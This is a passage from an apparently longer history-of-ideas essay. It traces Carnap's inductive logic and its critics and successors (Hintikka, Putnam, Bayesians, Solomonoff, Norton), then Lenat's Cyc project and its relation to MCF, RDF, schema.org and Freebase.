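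Carnap had a good reason for treating the balls alike, since nothing in logic favors one name over another, but he had no such reason for treating the groups alike. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg recounts in his 2018 thesis *Universal Prediction* that Carnap admitted the groups differ conspicuously in their logical features, and that only a study of m*'s consequences could justify it. Carnap promised that study for a second volume. Instead, in 1952, he published a short book in which m* is one of infinitely many methods.

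### The continuum of 1952

Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and that n_i of the n things observed so far were of kind i. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, the probability that the next thing is of kind i is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ can be any number from zero upwards. One way to read λ is as a number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, that the reasoner adds to the real ones. A large λ therefore makes for slow learning.

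Suppose there are two kinds of outcome, success and failure, and 8 of 10 trials have been successes. With λ = 0, the probability that the next trial is a success is 8/10, or 0.8. With λ = 2 it is 9/12, or 0.75, which is the value that m* gives. It is 0.65 with λ = 10 and about 0.53 with λ = 100, and it approaches 0.5 as λ grows further.

The formula follows from a few assumptions. The main ones are that the order of the observations makes no difference, that no kind has a head start, and that the probability for kind i depends only on n_i and n, however the other observations divide among the other kinds. (With only two kinds this last assumption is empty, and Carnap had to assume directly that the probability rises in a straight line with n_i.)

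None of these assumptions fixes λ. We can reject the two extremes, because λ = 0 makes a reasoner certain after a single red ball that the next will be red, and an infinite λ restores the equal weights that prevent learning. The best value in between depends on the world. A small λ does well if nearly all the balls are the same colour, and a large one if the colours are evenly mixed. Carnap noted in 1950 that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first wins more bets than the second. In 1952 he compared a scientist's choice of method to the choice of a saw or a car, which the owner replaces if it proves unsatisfactory.

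Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that this undermines the whole project. If we use experience to judge whether a value of λ is adequate, we need a justified way of doing so, which inductive logic was supposed to supply. Carnap later moved back towards choosing λ on principle, but he never found a principle that picks one value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* concludes that the project of specifying *the* inductive logic "falls apart" at this point.

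### Trouble with vocabulary and laws

In the 1950 system, degrees of confirmation also depend on the vocabulary. Carnap's own example was adding the word "hard" to a language that has "bright" and "hot". With the first two words there are four kinds of thing (bright and hot, bright and not hot, and so on), and adding "hard" makes eight.

The measure m* amounts to setting λ equal to the number of kinds, so the same evidence counts for less in a richer language. Suppose that 8 of 10 observed things were bright. The probability that the next thing is bright is 9/12 = 0.75 in a language whose only predicate is "bright". It falls to 10/14, about 0.71, when we add "hot", and to 12/18, about 0.67, when we also add "hard". With ten such predicates it is 520/1034, barely more than a half, even though we have learned nothing new about brightness.

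Carnap's first answer was to require a language that can express every quality things have, but no working scientist could know that a language meets this condition. He later required instead that adding new families of words should not change the old values. This removes the particular anomaly, but someone still has to choose the basic words, as Nelson Goodman had already shown with his puzzle about the artificial colour word "grue".

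Scientific laws raised a different problem. Take λ = k = 2 and ask how probable it is that n balls are all red. The first is red with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3 if the first was, the third with probability 3/4 if the first two were, and so on. Multiplying these gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. As n grows this shrinks towards zero, so in an infinite domain the law "all balls are red" has probability zero. Evidence doesn't help. After m red balls in a row, the probability that the next n are all red is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1), which also goes to zero however large m is. The same holds for every finite λ above zero.

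Carnap replied that people can make predictions without laws. After a million red balls, his method gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that the next one is red, and he thought this was the number that mattered in practice. Many critics found this unsatisfying because physicists do seem to give some credence to laws.

In 1966 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka showed how to avoid giving general laws a probability of zero. He gave some initial probability to each claim about which kinds of thing exist. In a simple version, we give a probability of 1/3 each to the claims that all the balls are red, that none are, and that there are some of both, and use Carnap's rule with λ = 2 only if there are some of both. A run of nine red balls is certain if all the balls are red and has probability 1/10 if there are some of both. After such a run, the law that all the balls are red therefore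 has probability 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/30), or about 0.91.

This repairs the fault, but nothing in logic requires the thirds, and Hintikka's full system has another parameter besides λ. It also has to give up Carnap's assumption that only n_i and n matter. Zabell, in *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996), points out that the continuum follows mathematically from that assumption, so anyone who keeps it has to accept the zero.

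### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam set out to prove that no better choice of function could save the project. In a paper he wrote in the mid-1950s and published in 1963, he proposed two conditions for an adequate inductive method. It should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, since scientists would, and its predictions should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no method meets both conditions.

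Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. For any computable method, we can construct a series of balls that defeats it. At each step, we compute the method's probability that the next ball is red. If that probability is above 1/2, the next ball is some other colour, and otherwise it is red. A computer could generate this series because the method is computable, yet the method never gives the ball that comes next a probability above 1/2.

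For Carnap's own rule with λ = 2, the construction produces a series that defeats the rule by alternating between red and not red forever. The rule initially gives red a probability of 1/2, so the first ball is red. The probability of red then rises to 2/3, so the next ball is not red. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the next ball is red, and so on. The pattern is obvious, but the rule cannot detect it because it ignores order. A more sophisticated rule could predict alternation, but the same construction would then produce another pattern that defeats it.

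Putnam contrasted this with what scientists do. They accept the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far and move to the next one when it fails. If anybody ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. The proof doesn't apply to this method because the method depends on which hypotheses people think of, and no function fixed in advance can contain that information.

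Carnap answered that his published systems did not assume that the balls are ordered, and that no physicist would take seriously Putnam's strange laws, such as one on which the balls at prime-numbered positions are red. He would consider only laws that relate a case to a fixed number of its neighbours. Sterkenburg finds the point about order weak, since Carnap himself planned to extend his logic to ordered series. Restricting the laws doesn't save the existing rule either, because the restriction still allows alternation, which relates each ball only to the one before it.

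People are still working on the conflict between Putnam's demands. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider languages that include arithmetic, as a language for physics must. Suppose that exactly the true sentences of arithmetic have probability 1. If some formula of arithmetic defined the probabilities, it would then also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can exist. So the probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, let alone computable. The most natural way of weakening the requirements makes them definable, but they are still not computable. (Logical induction, from agent foundations research, addresses a related problem.)

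Putnam therefore showed that a universal, computable inductive method is impossible. It is less clear whether Carnap ever fully hoped for one. He did state a plan to select a single function, but he gradually abandoned it.

### What other people took from it

Bayesian epistemology studies rational belief as degrees of probability that a believer revises in light of evidence. She starts with a set of probabilities, called a prior. When she learns some evidence E, her new probability for a hypothesis H becomes the probability she previously gave H assuming E.

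Carnap moved a long way towards this view. By 1963 he was calling his functions "rational credibility functions". He distinguished a person's credence, which is how strongly she believes something at a given time, from credibility, the starting point from which a rational person uses evidence to reach her credences. Over time he accepted more functions as starting points, though he still required them to treat individuals alike. Jeffrey, who edited Carnap's last papers on the subject, dropped that requirement and accepted any starting point that obeys the axioms of probability.

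Jeffrey also changed the account of evidence. Suppose someone glimpses a ball by candlelight and ends up 70 per cent sure that it is red. The usual rule for updating probabilities doesn't apply, because it requires her to be certain of what she has learned. Jeffrey's rule instead averages her probabilities supposing the ball is red and supposing it is not, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is. If her probability that the ball came from urn A was 0.8 supposing it was red and 0.3 supposing it was not, her new probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. On this view, which Jeffrey called radical probabilism, people can learn without becoming certain of anything.

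David Lewis in 1980 and Timothy Williamson in 1998 both kept Carnap's idea of an initial probability function that a reasoner has before any evidence. Both built theories on it and cited Carnap early in their papers, but neither adopted his way of defining the function.

Carnap's requirement that individuals count alike has become a standard tool of statistics under the name of exchangeability. A series is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many results of each kind it contains, whatever their order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable probabilities for an endless series reasons as if there were a fixed but unknown chance p of red on every draw, with her beliefs spread over the possible values of p. The probability of a particular series with r reds in n draws is then the average of

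p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

over those beliefs.

For Carnap's continuum, this spread of beliefs is what statisticians call a Dirichlet prior, with parameter λ/k for each kind. When λ = k = 2, the prior is flat, and all values of p are equally credible. The average of p^n over a flat prior is 1/(n + 1), the figure found above for n red balls in a row. Laws get probability zero because a flat prior gives zero probability to the single value p = 1. Hintikka's repair gives that value a positive probability.

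Ray Solomonoff took Carnap's project in a very different direction. He arrived at the University of Chicago in 1946 to study physics and took Carnap's course on probability. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, calls Carnap his most important teacher there. Solomonoff's 1964 paper uses Carnap's notation to state its problem, which is how strongly a long series of symbols confirms a particular continuation. Solomonoff liked that Carnap went from data to probabilities without first choosing a theory. But he disliked that the probabilities depended on the language, and that the data had less and less influence on predictions as the language grew.

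Solomonoff replaced Carnap's worlds with computer programs. Imagine that we feed a general-purpose computer a program made of random bits. Any particular 100-bit program has probability 1/2^100. The probability of a series is the total probability of the programs whose output begins with it, and we predict the next symbol by comparing the totals for the possible continuations. A program that prints "red, not red" forever is short, so the alternating series keeps a fair share of the probability however long it becomes, while a patternless series of a thousand results needs a program about a thousand bits long. Solomonoff's method therefore does learn that the colours alternate. It can also confirm laws. Li's *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?* shows that, with Solomonoff's prior, the hypothesis can gain support in any computable world where all ravens are black.

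Solomonoff's method is still open to Putnam's objection, though, because it learns every computable pattern but no computer can carry it out. As Sterkenburg explains, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, but nobody can tell at any stage how far off the current guess is. The language problem also returns, because the method's probabilities depend on the choice of computer. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given some fixed extra instructions, which limits how much their probabilities for the same series can differ, but those instructions can be arbitrarily long. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run, so users must apparently choose between a subjective method and a useless one.

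Solomonoff's work still had large effects. It made him one of three independent founders of algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. His work is also closely related to a branch of machine learning that combines the predictions of many methods.

A group of logicians centred on Manchester, including Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, has turned Carnap's inductive logic into a branch of mathematics called pure inductive logic. They study which symmetry principles imply which others, and have extended many of Carnap's results from simple properties to relations between several things. In *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, Hosni and Landes (2023) consider logical methods of this sort useful but underappreciated in reasoning under uncertainty. Pure inductive logic continues Carnap's work, but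 so far it seems to have few users outside the field, so it is a doubtful example of a by-product.

### What Carnap caused and what he rediscovered

Much of what Carnap is famous for in this area has an earlier or independent source.

| Idea | In Carnap | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 1950 | Laplace, over a century earlier |
| Treating individuals alike (exchangeability) | 1950 | W. E. Johnson 1924; de Finetti by 1931 |
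| The λ-continuum | 1952 | Johnson 1932 |
| Degrees of belief as betting rates that must obey the axioms | 1950 | Frank Ramsey 1926; de Finetti 1928 |

The Cambridge philosopher Johnson is the most awkward case. Carnap had read the relevant passage of Johnson's 1924 book and taken notes on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had evidently forgotten this by the late 1940s. Carnap's rediscovery of exchangeability is therefore poor evidence that such ideas arise independently, but Johnson's earlier work does show that they didn't depend on Carnap.

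Ramsey and de Finetti deserve more of the credit for Bayesian epistemology than Carnap does. Each argued independently that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This is still one of the main arguments for Bayesian epistemology. Sterkenburg traces what he calls the establishment view among Bayesians today to Ramsey, de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage. On this view, beliefs must obey the probability axioms and respond to evidence in the standard way, but the prior is unconstrained. The view would very likely exist even if Carnap had never written on induction.

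Zabell, in *Carnap on probability and induction* (2007), divides Carnap's method into two steps. Carnap first identified a broad class of possible probability functions, and here he largely agreed with Ramsey and de Finetti. He then tried to narrow the class, which set him apart from them and was the step that failed.

Zabell also observes that Carnap's logical notation made the subject accessible to a generation of philosophers but limited its influence in statistics, mathematics and the sciences. Statisticians who use Dirichlet priors therefore probably owe him very little. Philosophers owe him more because he gave them precise problems about confirmation. Jeffrey, who did much to make Bayesian epistemology a subject within philosophy, worked on these problems as Carnap's student. Without Carnap, philosophers would presumably still have found the work of Ramsey and de Finetti, but perhaps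 some years later and with different questions in mind.

Carnap also made his account of induction precise enough for critics to attack it and for Putnam to prove a theorem about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that proof became the basis of formal learning theory, which studies what kinds of pattern a method can be sure of finding eventually. Carnap deserves some credit for this, much as the founders of nonmonotonic logic do for the complaints that led to better test problems.

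Carnap's inductive logic has its strongest claim to have led to work that would not otherwise have happened in its documented influence on Solomonoff. Solomonoff's 1964 paper cites Carnap for its central question, and Carnap's archive contains four pages of notes from March 1951 headed with Solomonoff's name, though Sterkenburg found no sign that Carnap ever read the finished theory. But Solomonoff had been looking for a general method of discovery since he was about 16. He took the idea of measuring information from Claude Shannon and learned about Turing machines from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin published their own measures of complexity in 1965 and 1969, so that part of the theory would have arrived within a few years anyway. The use of such a measure for prediction is more likely to have depended on Solomonoff, and through him on Carnap.

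### Those who deny that it failed

Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, argues that the usual story judges Carnap by an aim he never had. On his reading, Carnap wanted to express people's inductive assumptions exactly, in ways useful in science and everyday life, and regarded the choice between systems as practical. Imre Lakatos had called the programme degenerating because he thought it had given up the search for true axioms. Groves replies that it was never searching for them, and that the steady growth in the range of systems was progress. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, similarly presents Carnap as an engineer looking for a good enough design.

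Carnap's writings give them a good deal of support. In the preface to his 1950 book, he states that m* may not be the best choice and serves mainly as an example. In 1966 he wrote that inductive logic was meant to improve our guesses and that nobody could claim a perfect method. But in the 1950 book he also announces a plan to select one function in the end, and the claim that confirmation is as objective as logical consequence loses most of its interest if everyone may choose a different λ. Carnap seems to have always been modest about m*, but to have become modest about the aim itself only after 1950.

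If Carnap's aim was to make useful tools, as on Groves's reading, then one test of his success is whether people used them. By Zabell's account, few scientists or statisticians did. Groves proposes an application to a debate about how statisticians choose between models, but he does so more than sixty years after Carnap's continuum.

### Norton's case against the Bayesians

The philosopher John Norton thinks that Bayesian epistemology shares the fault of Carnap's inductive logic. In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that any system of rules for induction has to treat some logically possible futures as less likely than others, or it would give no guidance. It therefore works only where the facts happen to suit it. Nineteenth-century philosophers looked to the uniformity of nature as the one fact that would suit a single system everywhere, but every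 version they tried was either false or too hedged to mean anything. Norton concludes that different domains need different inductive logics, and that the probability calculus is right for only some domains.

Norton accepts Bayesian methods where background facts supply the probabilities, as when a physical theory gives the chances of different outcomes. In those cases he calls them "a wonderful instrument". He objects to the claim that they apply universally. Objective Bayesians hold that any body of evidence fixes one correct prior, but Norton finds their rules for choosing it arbitrary, which is essentially the complaint about λ. Subjective Bayesians let people choose their own priors, so their results mix the evidence with personal opinion. Norton wanted to know how strongly the fossil record supports evolution, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

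One of Norton's examples is Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty, while infinitely many contain something. If we spread our probability roughly evenly over all of them, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton objects that nobody can reach such a strong conclusion from no information. The zero comes from the even spread, just as the failure to learn about the third ball came from giving Carnap's eight worlds equal weight.

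Many Bayesians would accept this example but deny that it counts against their view. On the establishment view, a prior is an assumption that nobody can justify absolutely, and Bayesian reasoning only works out what follows from it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, though it gives up what Carnap had hoped for in 1950. Norton replies that the axioms are assumptions too. If we know nothing about a ball's colour, we might want to say that the evidence supports "red", "blue" and "red or blue" equally, since it has no bearing on any of them. The addition rule allows this only if all three have probability zero, because the probability of "red or blue" must be the sum of the other two. Some Bayesians respond by using a set of probability functions to represent ignorance. Norton thinks they are imitating a different logic while still calling it probability.

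## From Cyc to shared vocabularies for web data

Anyone who used Carnap's inductive logic first had to choose the basic words of a language. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years on such choices. By 1995 his project, Cyc, had about 100,000 concepts and roughly a million statements about them, including that you have to be awake to eat, that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995) pointed out in *CYC* that textbooks and encyclopedias are unlikely to contain such facts, and that telling someone these facts would probably confuse or offend them.

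### Priming the pump

Before Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. The first, AM (1976), began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached prime numbers, but its later results were trivial arithmetic. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped Lenat design a fleet that won a tournament of a space-battle game, but eventually it too stopped finding anything new. Lenat concluded that people can keep making discoveries because they know a vast number of ordinary things and can draw analogies between them.

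Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) announced a decade of work on a large store of facts, rules of thumb and methods for reasoning with them. Expert systems, which were programs that applied rules collected from specialists, were brittle, and adding knowledge to them took a lot of labour. The three hoped to fix both faults. To illustrate the brittleness, Lenat liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it that the patient had reddish spots.

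Lenat and his co-authors argued that the second problem would shrink as the system grew. People learn something new by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences, so the more they know, the more they can learn. Suppose a program knows that treating a disease is in many ways like fighting a war, and has a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within. It could then suggest a matching rule for infections and fill in most of the details itself.

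Lenat thought a computer could not get this far by reading alone. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He held that statistics about words could not settle such cases, which are trivial for anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators. His team therefore planned to write the first million axioms by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. From the mid-1990s, Cyc was to continue learning by reading, and later by running its own experiments.

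Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had begun work on Cyc knowing they had little chance of success, but his forecasts during the project were bolder. In 1989 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha looked forward to a time, around 2000, when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it.

### Assertions and contexts

The engineers wrote their statements, or assertions, in a language called CycL, an extended form of ordinary predicate logic. Here is one:

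(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince) (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))

The prefix #$ marks a term that Cyc already has, and ?X is a variable. The assertion means that if X is a Canadian province, X is a political subdivision of Canada. With a second assertion that Manitoba is a Canadian province, Cyc can conclude that Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada and print the steps of the proof.

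Most everyday facts are harder to write down than this. We could express "John gave Mary a book" with a three-place relation, for the giver, the receiver and the gift. But that leaves no place to say that it happened last August, or in the library. Cyc's engineers borrowed a solution from the philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the giving as a thing in its own right, say Event123. They could then add as many facts about Event123 as they liked, one at a time.

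Almost every assertion in Cyc is true only by default, much as in nonmonotonic logic, and the system weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. At first, each assertion also had a number for how certain it was. Lenat's team stopped doing this because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and any two might have to be compared. They kept numbers only where they had real statistics, and otherwise recorded that one assertion was less likely than another.

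Cyc also had to handle assertions that contradict each other. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything. The engineers originally put all assertions into one large pool, where these two would clash. They later assigned each assertion to a context, or microtheory, with its own assumptions. The context for the statement about noses assumes, among other things, that people are healthy and sighted and that there is enough light. To use the statement in another context, Cyc has to add any assumption that the new context does not share. In the context of darkness, the statement becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses", which is consistent with not being able to see anything in the dark.

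Microtheories can represent conflicting beliefs as well as conflicting circumstances. A microtheory for Christianity can contain the assertion that Jesus is the son of God, and one for Islam the assertion that God has no son. A third microtheory can contain what the two religions share, and the other two can inherit from it.

This flexibility made it harder to add knowledge. According to *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 history of the project, there were more than 20,000 microtheories by 2010, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. Reasoning was also a problem, because no algorithm can draw every valid conclusion in a language as expressive as CycL. Lenat therefore gave up completeness and tried to make the common cases fast. His engineers wrote more than 1,000 special-purpose reasoning modules. By 2007 they had noticed that the system ran faster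 without its general-purpose reasoner, and in 2010 they switched that reasoner off altogether.

### Thirty million assertions

According to Liu, Cyc has about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build, or nearly $7 per assertion.

The number of assertions added per person-year suggests that Cyc never learned to read for itself. In 1995 Lenat reported a million assertions after a person-century of effort, or 10,000 for each person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 for each. These figures are crude, since the staff also wrote software and served customers. Lenat also considered the number of assertions a misleading measure, because one general assertion could replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc knew about a thousand occupations. One assertion that occupations rarely overlap, plus a thousand like "surgeons are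 doctors", saved the engineers from writing a million like "surgeons are rarely masons". Still, a machine that could read for itself would surely have raised the rate by more than 50 per cent.

Lenat also kept pushing back his forecasts. In 1990 he and Guha expected Cyc to be ready to learn by 1995. In 1995 he expected this within the next ten years. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007. By 2016 he was selling the system through a new company, Lucid. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes him giving "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason. But in 2023, the year of his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before it was added to Cyc. Because this comes from Cyc's founder, it is better evidence that the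 main aim was unmet than any critic's opinion.

Cyc did find paying customers. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, earned about half its early revenue from the American government, largely from military and intelligence agencies. It also built a system for the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in Ohio, that helped researchers find patients for studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system turned it into a database query. Lenat said this job needed only 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful to the hospital. But Liu argues that Cyc's known commercial uses were much like the services that Oracle and IBM sold. Some former employees have also suspected that customers could have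 got most of the benefit from simpler, specialized software.

Cycorp was still in business in 2025, so the programme is unfinished by the definitions used earlier. Lenat was right that a machine with common sense could learn a great deal by reading, but he was wrong that it needed the common sense first. Large language models have picked up enough common sense from text to routinely work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the demonstrators.

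### From CycL to RDF

Guha joined Cyc in May 1987, the year he took a master's degree in mechanical engineering. According to his curriculum vitae, he co-led the project until December 1994 and was responsible for the most general concepts in the knowledge base, the software for understanding English, and CycL. During those years he also earned a doctorate in computer science, with a thesis on contexts.

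In June 1995 Guha went to Apple, where he designed the Meta Content Framework (MCF), a format for describing what websites contain. Bray (2003), a software developer who later worked on MCF with him, recalls an application called Hotsauce that drew websites as small planetary systems users could fly around. Bray thought it was cool, but it did not catch on. In 1997 Guha moved to the browser company Netscape, and he and Bray wrote a new version of MCF that used XML, a general notation for structured documents.

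*Meta Content Framework Using XML* (Guha and Bray, 1997) describes the world as labelled arrows between things. An arrow labelled "author", for example, might run from a web page to John Brown. The labels are things too, so one can state facts about them. The specification's example is "pageSize", which applies to documents, has sizes in bytes as its values, and occurs exactly once for each document. Anyone can therefore define a new vocabulary in the same format as the data.

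Meanwhile, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, was developing the Resource Description Framework (RDF). RDF also breaks information into three-part statements. Guha helped create it, and he and Dan Brickley edited the March 2000 specification of RDF Schema, which adds a way to define classes and properties. The table compares some basic terms in the three languages.

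| Meaning | Cyc | MCF | RDF Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| This thing belongs to that class | isa | typeOf | type |
| Everything in this class is also in that one | genls | superType | subClassOf |
| What kind of thing can have this property | makesSenseFor (1985) | domain | domain |
| What kind of value the property can take | an entry in the property's own description (1985) | range | range |

Cyc's language closely resembles MCF and RDF, and Guha, who was responsible for it, also worked on the other two. But much of what they share is older than Cyc. The 1985 article on Cyc compares its language to KRL, a 1977 system, and to RLL, which Lenat had helped design by 1980. Guha and Bray wrote that languages of this sort were already well understood and that they did not want to reinvent them. W3C's *SW and RDF* (2001) lists MCF as only one of RDF's ancestors, along with a scheme for rating internet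 content, the cataloguing standards of digital libraries, XML and the wider field of knowledge representation.

MCF resembles Cyc more specifically in how it treats contradictions. If a program finds a contradiction within one block of MCF data, it should ignore the whole block. Blocks from different sources may contradict each other, and each application decides how to handle that. This is much cruder than Cyc's system of microtheories, but it follows the same principle that knowledge needs to be consistent only within small pieces. Guha had written his thesis on that subject, so it is reasonable to suspect a connection.

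### Schema.org

Guha hoped that MCF would let many websites contribute to a single description of the world. An early diagram shows facts about the singer Tori Amos from several sites joined into one graph. For years most sites had little reason to take part, but some narrow formats did well. One was RSS, which people used to follow news from their favourite sites. Guha created it at Netscape in 1999, fifteen years after Cyc began.

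Search engines eventually gave webmasters a reason to add structured data to their pages. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth explain in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* that Yahoo, and then Google, began to show details from a page's structured data in its search result. The search engines covered only a few subjects, eventually about ten, such as recipes and events. But each subject had its own vocabulary, and different search engines recommended different ones. Most webmasters didn't add any structured data, and those who did often made mistakes.

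In 2011 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing launched schema.org, a single vocabulary for people, places, products, events and much else. Guha, who had joined Google in 2005, started the project there. The first version had 297 classes and 187 relations. A restaurant can use the vocabulary to mark the booking time and address in a confirmation email. The customer's phone can then remind them when to leave, allowing for traffic.

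| Date | Share of pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 15% of crawled pages | 5 million |
| 2015 | 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion | at least 12 million |
| 2024 | – | over 45 million domains |

The first figures are Guha's, as Bergman (2013) reports them, the second are from Guha and colleagues, and the last is from Dublin Core's *Schema.org*. These sources may count sites differently, but that would not explain such large growth. In the 2015 sample, each page that used the vocabulary contained an average of 26 statements about six things, for a total of about 80 billion statements, compared with Cyc's 30 million. Most of them are about things like prices and opening hours, and would not teach a machine anything about tables or peanut butter.

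In 1995 Lenat suggested that Cyc could become the standard ontology of the web, an explicit, machine-readable list of the kinds of things that exist and the relations between them. His former colleague Guha later helped provide something similar, but it had a few hundred classes, compared with Cyc's 100,000 concepts. Guha and colleagues state that their hierarchy of classes is mainly meant to help people browse the vocabulary, not to represent common sense "à la Cyc".

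Schema.org's designers also departed from common practice in Cyc's field. In many older systems, they write, a property such as "start date" could apply to only one class. Events, reservations and offers all have start dates, so a designer had to invent a class that covered all three, with a name like "Temporally Commencable Activity". Schema.org lets the property apply to several classes. Its designers also considered a general theory of mass-produced items, since libraries and shops both need to distinguish a product from a particular copy of it, but they decided to handle books and printers differently.

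Guha and colleagues conclude that helping web search with simple problems was a better way to get data for artificial assistants than trying to design languages for intelligent agents directly. Guha had spent more than seven years on the second approach. He seems to have learned from its failure and changed what he did, although he and his co-authors present the lesson as one from web history and do not say that he learned it at Cyc.

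### OpenCyc

Cycorp also tried to share the contents of Cyc itself. In 2001 it released OpenCyc, a free subset that included much of the upper ontology, Cyc's network of very general concepts such as "thing", "event" and "collection". Researchers could also use a larger version called ResearchCyc. Later versions of OpenCyc came in the formats of the semantic web, a movement to make web data readable by machines. The makers of UMBEL, a smaller set of reference concepts for linking web data, drew on OpenCyc for its structure.

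These releases had little effect. In 2008 Cycorp released a version of OpenCyc that other programs could query over the web, but Liu searched for applications of it and found none. The last release of OpenCyc came out in 2012. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people were confusing OpenCyc, which was only a fragment of Cyc, with the whole system. ResearchCyc was no longer available by about 2019. Liu concludes that the spin-offs all closed without notable success, which seems fair for projects that depended on Cyc's contents.

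Cyc's methods may have spread more widely than its contents. Lenat said he coined the term "ontological engineer" in the mid-1980s, and his team learned a lot about the work. They wasted time trying to get the most general concepts exactly right. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, Lenat saw a Japanese counterpart of Cyc that first divided the world into things with souls and things without. Large trees were in one group and small trees in the other, so the Japanese engineers had to record twice that trees need water and sunlight, but that was the only harm. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of the most general categories makes a knowledge base longer but not useless.

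Schema.org's designers were equally relaxed about their hierarchy. Guha may have brought this attitude from Cyc, but even without working on Cyc, anyone who had to get millions of webmasters to use a vocabulary would soon have learned not to wait for a perfect one.

### Freebase and the demand for consistency

The inventor Danny Hillis and Lenat gave different accounts of how Cyc began. In an interview recorded in 2016, Hillis says he hired Lenat at his computer company, Thinking Machines, for a project to put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* into a computer and look for contradictions in it. The two disagreed, and by Hillis's account Lenat left with the project and turned it into Cyc. Lenat traced Cyc to the limits of AM and Eurisko. Both accounts could be partly true, since Cyc's first plan was to encode several hundred encyclopedia articles.

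Hillis thought that Lenat's mistake was to insist on logical consistency so that the machine could make deductions. When Hillis returned to the idea years later, he recorded who had asserted each fact and when. The database would record "Taiwan is a province of China" as a certain person's claim rather than as a fact, and could also record that somebody else had denied it. Users could decide later whom to believe. Many people could therefore add information at once without breaking anything, whereas Hillis says Cyc became increasingly hard to extend.

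Hillis's company Metaweb built Freebase along these lines, as a free database that anyone could add to. Google bought the company, and in 2012 it introduced its Knowledge Graph to show facts about well-known people and things beside search results. Guha and colleagues write that the Knowledge Graph was initially based on Freebase.

The criticism fits early Cyc better than the later system. By 1991 Lenat was arguing in print that a very large knowledge base could not be consistent as a whole and did not need to be. Microtheories could easily represent both views of Taiwan, but a specialist had to decide which context each statement belonged in. Freebase required only a record of where each statement came from, which was an advantage for a database with many contributors but made deduction harder.

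The Knowledge Graph also restored some order. According to Guha and colleagues, Google took more care than most web projects to establish from the start which entries referred to the same person or thing, and to fit new data into existing records. Without this work, facts about Tori Amos from different sources would not be linked. Freebase had shown that contributors could disagree about the facts, but a useful database still had to identify the person or thing they disagreed about.

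Cyc deserves at most a little credit for Freebase. Hillis appears to have applied a lesson from Cyc, but he adds that he "always knew" consistency was the wrong idea. If he did, he would presumably have designed Freebase in much the same way without Cyc, whose difficulties only confirmed what he already thought. His memory may be colored by hindsight, since people tend to remember having been right all along. Cyc deserves even less credit for the Knowledge Graph, which also depended on Google's money and engineers.

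### How much of this would have happened anyway

The best case for Cyc's indirect payoff is that it trained Guha. He arrived with degrees in mechanical engineering and left as an expert in knowledge representation who had worked on a far larger system than most researchers had. Without Cyc, he might have gone into a different field. He went on to spend much of his career on ways for machines to share structured information, and in 2025 he joined Microsoft to work on another web project, NLWeb.

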